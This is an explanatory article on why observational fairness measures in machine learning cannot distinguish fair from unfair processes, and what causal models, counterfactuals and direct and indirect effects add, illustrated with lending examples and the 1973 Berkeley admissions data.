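# Why observational data cannot settle fairness in machine learning, and what causal models add

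## What is a fairness measure, and what is a causal model?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether systems that learn from data treat people worse because of traits such as race or sex, and of how to build systems that do not. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use such systems to predict, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will reoffend, and then act on the prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of formal tests of fairness. Most are statistical tests that compare rates between groups in a table of past cases. A smaller body of work, most of it since 2017, examines how the figures in the table came about, particularly whether group membership influenced the decision and by what route. This requires a causal model, an explicit set of assumptions about what influences what. The two approaches can give different results because a process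 that most people would call fair and one that most would call unfair sometimes produce the same table.

### A bank and its applicants

Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. For each applicant it has features X, such as income and credit history. It may also know a protected attribute A, a trait such as race or sex on which decisions should not discriminate. For simplicity, A is 0 or 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. A learning program uses past records to produce a rule, whose output for a new applicant is Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 meaning "approve". Many lenders first compute a score, roughly an estimate of the chance of repayment, and approve everyone above some threshold.

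The expression P(Y = 1 | A = 0) stands for the share of people in group 0 who repay. The vertical bar means "among cases where".

This set-up assumes that the prediction does not influence the outcome. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives a counterexample in which a school predicts that a student will drop out and steps in to help, making dropping out less likely. The set-up also assumes that Y measures the right thing. A repayment record is fairly close to what a bank cares about, but an arrest record is a much worse measure of crime.

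### Unawareness

The oldest idea is to leave the protected attributes, A, out of the decision. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) states that under this rule, called unawareness, an algorithm is fair so long as the decision process does not explicitly use protected attributes. In symbols, Ŷ = f(X), not f(X, A).

X usually contains enough information to predict A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call ways of predicting the protected attribute from other features "redundant encodings". No single feature has to predict A well. In the textbook's example, visiting the website Pinterest had a slight statistical link with being female in the United States, far too slight to guess anyone's sex from. A whole browsing history holds many such links, which together allow a good guess. If a program has found A useful for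 prediction and an engineer deletes the A column, the program will tend to reconstruct A from the other features and end up with practically the same rule. Deleting the column can also do harm where A matters for good reasons, as with drugs whose proper use differs by ancestry.

### Three measures that compare rates

The other three measures need numbers, so the following example uses invented figures. It assumes, unrealistically, that the bank later finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid.

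| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 45 | 30 |
| Would default, and approved | 10 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 55% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 82% | 67% |
| Repayment rate among the refused | 33% | 18% |

**Demographic parity** holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

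P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The bank fails this test because it approves 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro objected to the measure for two reasons. A bank could pass by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. And a perfect predictor, which approved only the 60 people in one group and the 40 in the other who would repay, would fail.

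**Equalized odds** is what Hardt and colleagues proposed instead. It requires the same true positive rate (the share approved among those who would repay) and the same false positive rate (the share approved among those who would default) in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The bank passes because its rates are 75 percent and 25 percent in both groups. A perfect predictor always passes. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for y = 1, so that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one in both groups.

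**Predictive parity** turns the condition round. Among people with the same prediction, every group should have the same rate of the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 1), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

The bank fails predictive parity, because an approved applicant has an 82 percent chance of repaying in group 0 but only a 67 percent chance in group 1. Scores, unlike yes-or-no decisions, often come close to predictive parity without any effort to achieve it. In the textbook's example, an ordinary model learned to predict income from US census data for three large states, with no fairness constraint, and its scores meant nearly the same thing in each of the three largest racial groups. A regulator who required this property of scores might therefore change little.

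It is no accident of the invented figures that the bank passes one test and fails the next. Write p for the share of a group that would repay, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. The repayment rate among the approved is then

TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

If equalized odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups and only p differs. As long as neither rate is zero, the groups must then have different repayment rates among approved applicants. Equalized odds and predictive parity therefore cannot both hold when the groups' overall repayment rates differ and the bank makes some mistakes in both directions, which is nearly always the case.

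### What makes a measure observational

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a criterion observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of A, X, Y and Ŷ, that is, on how often each combination of values occurs. The three measures above do not need X. If A, Y and Ŷ are each either 0 or 1, there are eight combinations, so an auditor can calculate all three measures from eight frequencies, without access to the rule or a theory of why one group repays less often.

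Unawareness is different because it depends on the rule's inputs. Suppose one bank's rule uses an applicant's group directly, and another's uses a postcode that happens to match the group perfectly. The two banks can have identical tables of A, X, Y and Ŷ, but only the second bank's rule is unaware.

Psychologists working on educational testing had close versions of all these rate comparisons by the 1960s and 1970s, before computer scientists took them up. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test score is fair if knowing someone's group does not improve predictions made from the score. In 1971, Richard Darlington showed that four such criteria conflict except in degenerate cases.

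The causal work of 2017 responded to the limits of this statistical work. Hardt and colleagues had constructed two scenarios that no observational criterion can tell apart, but they had deliberately avoided causal assumptions about particular features, so they had no formal way to say why the scenarios differed. Kilbertus and colleagues, who included Hardt, started from that result and used causal graphs to state the difference. Kusner and colleagues came to causal models in the same year from the conflict between the statistical criteria and from the older idea that similar individuals should receive similar predictions.

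### Seeing and setting

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is the probability that Y is 1 given that we observe A to be 1. It can differ from P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)), the probability that Y would be 1 if someone intervened to set A to 1, whatever its value would otherwise have been.

Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, explain the gap with a health example. In this example, A is weekly exercise, Y is heart health, and C is age, which affects both exercise and heart health. In a made-up population that is half young and half old, 80 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old exercise. A young person has a healthy heart with probability 0.9 if they exercise and 0.8 if they don't. For an old person, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. Exercise therefore raises the probability of a healthy heart by 0.1 at either age.

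Now look only at the people who exercise. Four in five of them are young, so the share with healthy hearts is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Among those who do not exercise it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. The gap is 0.28, nearly three times the real benefit, because the comparison is largely one of young people with old. If everybody exercised, by contrast, the population would still be half young and half old, and the share would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. If nobody did, it would be 0.65. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the age groups:

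- seeing: P(Y | A = a) = Σ P(Y | A = a, C = c) · P(C = c | A = a)
- setting: P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, C = c) · P(C = c)

(The sums run over the values c of C.) Every number on the right-hand side of the second line comes from ordinary data, but we cannot learn from the data that age is the only variable we need to adjust for. We have to assume that nothing else affects both exercise and the heart. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the general point that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of an associational analysis.

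### Graphs, networks and equations

There are several ways to write such assumptions down, and some of them commit the modeller to more than others.

A **causal graph** is a diagram without cycles whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The graph for the exercise example has the arrows C → A, C → Y and A → Y. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows forward are its descendants. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct influence on another, which is usually a stronger claim than the one an arrow represents.

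A **causal Bayesian network** adds to the graph a conditional probability distribution for each variable given its parents. The product of these distributions is the joint distribution, here P(C) · P(A | C) · P(Y | A, C). The network is causal because each factor represents a separate mechanism, which one can change without changing the others. To compute the effect of do(A = 1), one replaces P(A | C) with a distribution that sets A to 1 with certainty, and leaves P(C) and P(Y | A, C) unchanged. This removes the arrow from C to A in the graph.

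A **structural causal model** replaces the probabilities with equations. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) defines it as having four parts: background factors U that the model does not explain, variables V that it does, a function for each variable in V that computes it from its parents and its background factors, and a probability distribution over U. All randomness in the model comes from U. Once the values of U are set, solving the equations in order determines every variable in V. An intervention do(A = a) replaces the equation for A with A = a.

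Kusner and colleagues have a small example that bears on the bank. Whether someone defaults depends partly on whether that person has a job. Employment E depends on group A and on two background factors, namely whether the person is qualified (Q) and whether the potential employer is prejudiced (P) against group 1. The equation reads:

E = 1 if Q = 1 and (P = 0 or A = 0); otherwise E = 0

A qualified member of group 1 gets the job only from an unprejudiced employer. Suppose 60 percent of people in either group are qualified and 30 percent of employers are prejudiced, independently of each other. Then 60 percent of group 0 have jobs, and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent of group 1. A causal Bayesian network over A and E contains just those two figures, 0.60 and 0.42, while the structural model also specifies how qualifications and employer prejudice produce them.

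The reasons matter when the question is about one person. Suppose two banks each have two loan officers who receive applications at random, and no one records which officer handles which application. At the first bank, one officer approves everybody and the other refuses everybody. At the second, one officer approves only group 0 and the other approves only group 1. Both banks approve half of each group, and setting A to either value leaves the approval rate at one half in both. The two banks have the same graph and the same causal Bayesian network over A and Ŷ. But if a refused applicant from group 1 had belonged to group 0 instead, the first bank would still have refused them, while the second would certainly have approved them.

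The equations add **counterfactuals**, statements about what would have happened to this same case had one variable been different. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) also distinguishes models with equations from causal Bayesian networks. Computing the probabilities of statements that involve interventions is straightforward with equations but far from straightforward in a causal Bayesian network, and a recent paper by Beckers found that a method Judea Pearl had given for doing so was wrong. Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this formalism, has arranged seeing, setting and imagining otherwise as three rungs of a "Ladder of Causation", which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) treats mathematically. In general, knowledge from a lower rung does not settle questions on a higher one,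 and in the example of the two banks, even complete knowledge of the second rung does not settle the third.

### When controlling for a variable helps, and when it harms

Controlling for a variable means comparing people who have the same value of it, then averaging the results across all its values. Whether this is safer than leaving the variable out depends on where the variable sits in the graph, but analysts often control for every variable they have, on the theory that more control is safer.

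A **confounder** is a common cause of two variables. In the exercise example, age is a confounder of exercise and heart health, and controlling for it reduced the apparent benefit of exercise from 0.28 to the true value of 0.10.

A **mediator** lies on the causal route from one variable to another. Employment is a mediator if group membership affects a person's chance of a job and the job affects repayment. Someone who wants the whole effect of A on repayment should leave employment alone, because comparing only employed people with employed people and jobless with jobless removes the very part of the effect that runs through the job market. (Someone who wants to know what A does apart from employment has a reason to hold it fixed, though that is a different question.)

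A **collider** is a common effect of two variables. Suppose that half of all applicants have a high income, half have a clean credit record, the two are unrelated, and a bank approves anyone with at least one of them. Every approved applicant with a low income must then have a clean record, but only half of those with a high income do. Among approved borrowers, high earners therefore have worse credit records, but only because of the approval rule. An analyst in lending can easily mistake this pattern for one that holds among all applicants, because the bank normally sees repayment only for the people it has approved. Using that data already controls for approval, which is the collider.

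The **back-door criterion** turns these cases into a rule. A back-door path from A to Y is any path, whichever way its later arrows point, that starts with an arrow *into* A. Such paths carry association that is not an effect of A. A set of variables C is a safe choice of controls if no variable in C is a descendant of A, and if C blocks every back-door path from A to Y. When both conditions hold, the weighted sum from the exercise example gives the causal effect, with C now standing for the whole set:

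P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, C = c) · P(C = c)

The condition about descendants excludes mediators. Blocking takes more care, because controlling for a confounder or an intermediate step closes a path, but controlling for a collider opens a path that was closed. One variable can be a confounder on one path and a collider on another. Chiappa and Isaac give a graph in which C is a common cause of A and Y and has two causes of its own, one that also influences A and one that also influences Y. Controlling for C closes the path A ← C → Y but opens a longer one on which C is a collider. Controlling also for the variable that influences both C and Y closes the longer path.

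In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024) report that many students of statistics and econometrics are frustrated with how the traditional literature treats "bad control". They propose using graphs to tell good controls from bad ones, which works if the graphs are correct. But for many graphs with unmeasured confounders, no formula recovers the effect from observational data. Researchers call such an effect non-identifiable, and the only way to learn it is to carry out the intervention.

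### Computing a counterfactual

Given a structural causal model, a counterfactual takes three steps.

1. Update the background factors on the evidence: work out which values of U are still possible for this case, and how likely each is. (The technical name is abduction.)
2. Set the variable: replace its equation with the value of interest.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the updated background factors.

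A commuter's choice between two routes shows why the updating matters. Every morning the commuter tosses a coin to pick route 0 or route 1. On half of all days, traffic is bad everywhere (U = 1). Separately, each route has an accident with probability 1/2, represented by two more background factors, U₀ and U₁. A route is clear only if U = 0 and the route has no accident.

Today the commuter took route 1 and got stuck. Would route 0 have been clear?

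Skip the first step, and the answer is the chance that route 0 is clear on any given morning: 1/2 for a good day times 1/2 for no accident, or 1/4. But the jam on route 1 is evidence about today. Of the four equally likely combinations of U and U₁, it excludes one, a good day with no accident on route 1. Three are left:

| Day (U) | Accident on route 1 (U₁) | Probability now |
|---|---|---|
| good | yes | 1/3 |
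| bad | yes | 1/3 |
| bad | no | 1/3 |

The chance of a good day has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. The jam carries no information about accidents on the other road, so U₀ stays at 1/2. With the route set to 0, the chance that the other road would have been clear is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. This is lower than usual because traffic was probably bad everywhere that day.

The same three steps apply to the employment equation. We start with someone from group 1 who has no job. In that group, 58 percent have no job, 40 percent because they are not qualified and 18 percent because they are qualified but met a prejudiced employer. The chance that this person is qualified and met prejudice is therefore 18/58, or about 31 percent. If we set A to 0 and run the equation again, the person has a job with probability 0.31.

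An auditor might instead try a shortcut, changing only the entry for A in the applicant's file and seeing whether the bank's decision changes. This leaves "unemployed" in the file. The counterfactual has to let employment change too, because A affects employment, and the bank may well decide differently about an applicant with a job. Kusner and colleagues base their definition of fairness, counterfactual fairness, on the full calculation. That calculation requires the equation, which rests on an assumption about how employers hire. Employment records would have supplied the 0.60 and the 0.42, but the 31 percent came from that assumption.

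## Can a fair and an unfair process produce the same data?

A fair and an unfair process can produce the same data. Hardt and colleagues constructed two lending scenarios that most people would judge differently, even though group, score and repayment have the same joint distribution in both. In one scenario, the lender's best score uses group membership as well as the person's financial record. In the other, the best score is the person's income.

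### The two scenarios

In the **record scenario**, group membership affects whether people repay, and a person's financial record depends only on whether they would repay. Among people who would repay, records are equally good in both groups. But one group repays more often, so the lender predicts best by adding a bonus for that group and a penalty for the other. If group membership (A) is not on file, a redundant encoding, such as the languages someone speaks at home, can stand in for it.

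In the **income scenario**, group membership A affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment. A lender who knows an applicant's income therefore can't predict repayment any better by also knowing A.

In the exact version below, A and Y take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 to keep the formulas short. Y = 1 still means "repays". Records and incomes are on a scale where 0 is average.

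| | Record scenario | Income scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Causal order | group → repayment → record | group → income → repayment |
| Group | A is 1 or −1, half each | A is 1 or −1, half each |
| Next step | P(Y = 1 \| A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)) | income comes from a bell curve around a + 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), otherwise from one around a − 1 |
| Last step | record = Y + noise | P(Y = 1 \| income = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)) |
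| Best score | A + record | income |

The bell curves are Gaussian distributions with variance 1, and the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The logistic curve 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)) turns any number x into a probability. The corresponding odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, are exp(2x), which is easier to work with. In the record scenario, 88 percent of group 1 and 12 percent of group −1 repay. Real groups rarely differ that much, but the argument works for smaller differences too.

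### Why the distributions agree

Three things determine the joint distribution of group, score and repayment: the relative size of each group, the distribution of scores within each group, and the chance of repayment for each combination of group and score.

1. The groups are the same size in both scenarios.
2. In the record scenario, the score of someone in group a is a + Y + noise. It therefore follows a bell curve around a + 1 for people who repay and one around a − 1 for people who don't, and the share who repay is 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)). This is exactly how the other scenario generates incomes.
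3. Before the lender looks at the record, the odds that a member of group a repays are exp(2a). A record of x multiplies these odds by exp(2x), which is the height at x of a bell curve around 1 divided by the height of one around −1. Someone with score r has a record of r − a, so the odds of repayment are exp(2a) · exp(2(r − a)) = exp(2r). The group has dropped out. In the income scenario the odds are exp(2r) by construction.

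Two applicants both have a record of 0.5. The applicant from group 1 scores 1.5 and has a 95 percent chance of repaying, while the applicant from group −1 scores −0.5 and has a 27 percent chance. In the income scenario, the same two rows of the table describe people with incomes of 1.5 and −0.5.

Every observational criterion is therefore satisfied in both scenarios or in neither. This also holds for the best score that satisfies equalized odds, which is the record alone in the record scenario and income minus A in the income scenario.

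| | Best score | Best score under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | fails | fails |
| Equalized odds | fails | passes |
| Same score, same chance of repayment (predictive parity for scores) | passes | fails |

In the record scenario, the score that looks like profiling violates equalized odds, and the score based on personal records satisfies it. In the income scenario, the score that treats people with equal incomes equally violates equalized odds, and the score that is lowered for members of one group and raised for members of the other satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues call this adjustment "corrective discrimination".

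Adding columns to the data does not by itself distinguish the two scenarios. Suppose that both lenders' files contain group, repayment, record and income, and that income always equals A + record. In the record scenario, group and record determine income, which does not affect repayment. In the income scenario, the "record" is income minus the group difference. The two files still have the same distribution.

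### Unresolved discrimination

To distinguish the scenarios, Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if A influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives the example of an employer who must not discriminate by country of origin but may require certain language skills, which often depend on country of origin.

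A prediction shows **unresolved discrimination** if the causal graph contains a path of forward-pointing arrows from A to the prediction that does not pass through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every route from A to the decision counts as a problem until someone justifies it. Choosing which variables count as resolving requires a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the graph. Someone who thinks the income gap itself results from injustice may well refuse to count income as resolving.

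Two special cases of the definition are causal counterparts of demographic parity and equalized odds. If there are no resolving variables, the definition forbids any causal path from A to the prediction, much as demographic parity forbids any statistical association between them. If the outcome Y is the only resolving variable, A may influence the prediction only through Y, which is the causal idea behind equalized odds.

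Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no observational criterion can in general determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. This holds even if we already know which variables are resolving, and even for the best possible predictor, with or without an equalized odds constraint.

The two scenarios have identical distributions, but when income is the resolving variable, only the record scenario has unresolved discrimination. In the income scenario, the only route from A to the best score is A → income → score, which passes through the resolving variable. In the record scenario, the lender computes the score from A and the record, so the routes are A → score and A → repayment → record → score, and neither passes through income. A criterion that uses only the distribution must give the same answer for both scenarios, so it cannot detect unresolved discrimination.

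The contrast appears for the best score under equalized odds if repayment is the resolving variable instead. In the record scenario, A affects that score only through repayment. In the income scenario, A affects it directly and through income, but not through repayment. A score can therefore satisfy equalized odds even if A affects it by routes other than the outcome.

### A rule that leaves no trace

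*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler and more extreme example. A university has two departments, numbered 0 and 1, and the sexes are also numbered 0 and 1. Most, but not all, applicants choose the department whose number matches their sex. The committee tosses a fair coin for each applicant, admitting on heads if sex and department match and on tails if they differ.

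The admission rate is one half for each sex in each department. But if we take any applicant, keep the department and the coin toss as they were, and change only the applicant's sex, the decision reverses. (Keeping the department fixed is essential. If the change of sex also sent the applicant to the other department, the decision would stay the same.)

As with the bank whose two loan officers each approved only one group, an experiment would not expose this rule, because the committee would still admit half of the applicants in every combination of sex and department. Only a log of the coin tosses would reveal it. This may not be discrimination in the ordinary sense, since neither sex does worse, but the rule uses sex in every decision, and no table of sex, department and admission can show that.

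Bhadane and colleagues also compared four definitions of a fair admissions process, one observational and three causal, assuming that no unmeasured factor influences more than one of the three variables. Some definitions are stricter than others, and the coin rule satisfies the loosest but not the strictest. Yet the set of tables that fair processes can produce is the same under all four definitions.

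### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result, the **causal hierarchy theorem**, which implies that these examples are not isolated. For almost every structural causal model, another model produces the same observational data but implies a different answer to some question about interventions. For almost every model, there is also another that implies the same answers about all interventions but a different answer about some counterfactual. Here, "almost every" means that the exceptions make up a vanishing share of all possible models.

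Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that an analyst studying fairness with only observational data can almost never recover the counterfactual distribution from it, and so needs assumptions. The theorem applies to data without assumptions, so analysts who make assumptions can still answer some causal questions. For example, anyone willing to assume that age is the only confounder can calculate the effect of exercise on the heart.

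### The objection from faithfulness

Both lending scenarios depend on a cancellation. In the record scenario, A affects repayment directly, but once we know the score, also knowing A does not help us predict repayment, because the factor exp(2a) from the group cancels the exp(−2a) from subtracting the group bonus. In the income scenario, a matching cancellation occurs between group and "record" among people with the same outcome.

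Many methods for learning causal graphs from data rule out such cancellations by assuming **faithfulness**, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the structure of the graph makes them independent. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, illustrate a violation with linear equations. Suppose V₁ raises V₂ by 3 and V₃ by 2, and that V₄ = −2V₂ + 3V₃ + noise. The total influence of V₁ on V₄ is −2 · 3 + 3 · 2 = 0, so the two are independent even though V₁ affects V₄ through both V₂ and V₃. Changing any one coefficient slightly would make them dependent.

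If we assume faithfulness, the independences in the data narrow the possible graphs to a small class. The two lending scenarios have graphs in different classes, so under that assumption we could tell them apart from the data. This is a serious objection, since exact cancellations are rare in nature.

Kilbertus and colleagues reply that designers tune a predictor, unlike a natural process, and that tuning often produces exact cancellation. The best score in the record scenario is an example. If membership of a group multiplied the odds of repayment by some other factor, the best score would contain a different bonus, and A would again be redundant once we knew the score. Fairness constraints can also produce exact cancellation. Baer and colleagues examine a loan model in which race affects credit rating and credit rating affects repayment. In this model, no useful score based on the rating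 alone satisfies equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to include race in the score so that its direct influence cancels its influence through the rating. In their construction, the lender also has to add random noise to some groups' scores. Kilbertus and colleagues' own method for removing the influence of a proxy also works by cancellation.

The reply works well for an auditor who sees only group, score and outcome. It works less well for one who also sees the raw features, because the lender does not design income, and real incomes would show the second cancellation only by coincidence. A finite sample often cannot distinguish an exact cancellation from a near one, however, so the difference may be hard to use in practice.

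Assuming faithfulness would not remove every ambiguity. Suppose an insurer finds that members of one religion have more car accidents. Religion may influence driving, or personality may influence both religion and driving. Both explanations fit the same figures without any effects cancelling out.

### What time order and meaning can rule out

Some causal graphs are impossible because causes come before their effects. An admission decision cannot affect the applicant's earlier choice of department, and that choice cannot affect the applicant's sex. Time order also counts against the record scenario as described, in which Y affects the record. If Y is the repayment of a loan that the bank has not yet granted, it cannot have affected an existing record. Baer and colleagues doubt that features affected by the outcome are common, since lenders and employers usually collect features before the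 outcome occurs.

In a more realistic version, a hidden trait such as reliability affects both the record and later repayment. This fixes the time order, but the score is ambiguous again. Once the lender's best score is known, A still doesn't help predict repayment, so the same figures for group, score and repayment could come from a world in which A affects a single feature and that feature alone determines repayment.

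An auditor has to know what the columns mean to rule out that possibility. If the lender's figure comes from tax returns, the lender did not compute it by adding a group bonus to a credit record. An auditor who can read the lender's code can also check whether A is an input, but the code will not show whether an input such as home language affects repayment or is only a proxy for A.

Observational measures are still useful, because more detailed tables can separate processes that a single figure cannot. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two models of a university, both with a gap of 14 percentage points between men's and women's admission rates. In one, the university ignores sex, but men apply more often to the department that admits more people. In the other, it ignores department and favours men. Comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department distinguishes the two models.

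Data can also count against fairness more firmly than for it. If no unmeasured factor influences more than one of the variables, as Bhadane and colleagues assume, a real difference between the sexes within a department is incompatible with all four of their definitions of a fair process. If there is no difference, the process could still be fair or unfair. Hardt and colleagues similarly recommend their own measure as a way to find and measure possible problems for people who know the field to investigate. When a lender's score fails equalized odds, the investigation has to find out whether the lender is profiling its applicants or relying on an income gap that arose elsewhere.

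## What do the Berkeley admissions figures show?

The University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications to its 101 graduate departments for the autumn of 1973. It admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and about 35 percent of the 4,321 women. Writers on causal fairness use these figures more than any others because the gap largely disappears between men and women who applied to the same department.

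### Where the gap went

In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined whether applicants' sex had influenced Berkeley's graduate admissions decisions. They used "bias" to mean a link between sex and admission too strong to be chance, and "discrimination" to mean decisions influenced by sex where sex has no bearing on an applicant's qualifications. The campus-wide figures clearly showed bias by their definition. Berkeley would have admitted about 1,771 women if sex and admission had been unrelated, but it admitted 1,494, or 277 fewer.

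Since departments made most of the admissions decisions, Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible for women's lower admission rate. Of the 85 departments where they could compare men and women, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64.

The six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications, show how this can happen. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the percentages, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the raw counts. Both label the departments A to F, but this report uses 1 to 6 to avoid confusion with the variable A.

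| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Women's rate minus men's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) | +20 |
| 2 | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) | +5 |
| 3 | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) | −3 |
| 4 | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) | +2 |
| 5 | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) | −4 |
| 6 | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) | +1 |
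| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (44.5%) | 1,835 | 557 (30.4%) | −14 |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four departments and slightly lower rates in two, yet their overall rate was 14 percentage points lower. Just over half of the men applied to departments 1 and 2, which admitted more than 60 percent of their applicants. Ninety-three percent of the women applied to the other four, which admitted no more than 37 percent of either sex.

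This is an example of **Simpson's paradox**, in which a pattern that holds within the parts of a population disappears or reverses in the whole. The Berkeley figures don't meet the strict definition, which requires every part to show the opposite of the overall pattern, because departments 3 and 5 do not. *A First Course in Causal Inference* has a medical example that does meet it. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded more often than a small puncture, both for small stones (93 against 87 percent) and large ones (73 against 69 percent). Over all patients, surgery succeeded less often (78 against 83 percent) because patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, had surgery more often.

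The arithmetic is the same in both examples, but stone size is a confounder because it affects which treatment a patient gets, while department choice is a mediator if sex affects it. Controlling for department is reasonable when asking how committees treated the applications in front of them, but a mistake when asking how being a woman affected an applicant's chance of getting into graduate school at Berkeley.

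To assess the admissions committees, Bickel and colleagues multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by that department's overall admission rate. Adding up the results gave an expected total of 1,433 women admitted. The departments had admitted 1,493, a surplus of 60 that would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The four previous years showed no significant difference in either direction. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the committees "seem quite fair on the whole" and that the campus-wide gap came from earlier stages of education, where women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded fields. Part of their explanation was that fewer women had the preparation for mathematical subjects, and the departments that required less mathematics tended to be harder to get into.

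### Direct and indirect effects

The usual causal graph for Berkeley has arrows from sex to department (A → D), from department to admission (D → Y), and, if the committees took sex into account, from sex to admission (A → Y). A is 0 for men and 1 for women, and Y is 1 for applicants who were admitted.

There is more than one way to measure the strength of that arrow. Most later work on fairness has adopted the definitions in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Let Y(a, D(a′)) be the decision on an applicant whose sex is set to a, at the department that applicant would have chosen if their sex were a′.

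- The **controlled direct effect** at department d is P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1, D = d)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0, D = d)). Imagine sending every applicant to department d, first all as women and then all as men. Each department has its own controlled direct effect.
- The **natural direct effect** is P(Y(1, D(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, D(0)) = 1). Everyone applies where they would have applied as a man, and only the sex that the committee sees changes.
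- The **natural indirect effect** is P(Y(0, D(1)) = 1) − P(Y(0, D(0)) = 1). The committee treats everyone as a man, and only the choice of department changes, from what it would have been as a man to what it would have been as a woman.

The natural direct effect is called "natural" because each applicant keeps their own department, so nobody has to pick one for the comparison. Pearl presented this effect as a translation of the criterion that courts apply to sex discrimination in hiring, which is whether the employer would have decided differently about the same person, with the same qualifications, if that person had been of the other sex.

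Natural effects are counterfactual. Nobody can observe which department a particular woman would have chosen as a man. But if no hidden factor influences more than one of the three variables, the table is enough to compute the average:

natural direct effect = Σ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, D = d) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, D = d)] · P(D = d | A = 0)

The sum runs over the departments. It takes the difference between women's and men's admission rates in each one and weights it by the share of men who applied there. To compute it for Berkeley, we combine each sex's admission rates with each sex's department choices:

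| | Men's department choices | Women's department choices |
|---|---|---|
| Men's admission rates | 44.52% | 30.25% |
| Women's admission rates | 51.62% | 30.35% |

In the Berkeley figures, the overall admission rates were 44.52 percent for men and 30.35 percent for women. If men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the women's rate in each, 51.62 percent of them would have been admitted. The natural direct effect is therefore 7.1 percentage points in favour of women.

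We can also start from the women, using the same formula with the sexes swapped, so that the weights are women's department choices. If all 1,835 women had kept the departments they chose but the committees had treated them as men, the departments would have admitted 555 of them. They actually admitted 557, a difference of 0.1 percentage points, so by this measure sex had almost no effect.

Department 1 accounts for most of the disagreement between the two figures. Its admission rate was 20 percentage points higher for women than for men, and it received 31 percent of the men's applications but only 6 percent of the women's. If the six departments had admitted men at the same rates as women, they would have admitted 191 more men, 168 of them in department 1. Freedman and colleagues use a third set of weights, each department's share of all applicants, which gives admission rates of 39 percent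 for men and 43 percent for women.

The figure of 0.1 is more relevant to a complaint that Berkeley discriminated against women, because it describes what would have happened to the women who applied. The 7.1 points depend heavily on how departments 1 and 2 would have treated large numbers of women, which is inferred from how they treated 108 and 25 women. Bickel and colleagues also weighted departments by women's choices. Their surplus of 60, out of 4,321 women, is about 1.4 points for the whole campus, although they compared women with all applicants rather than with men alone.

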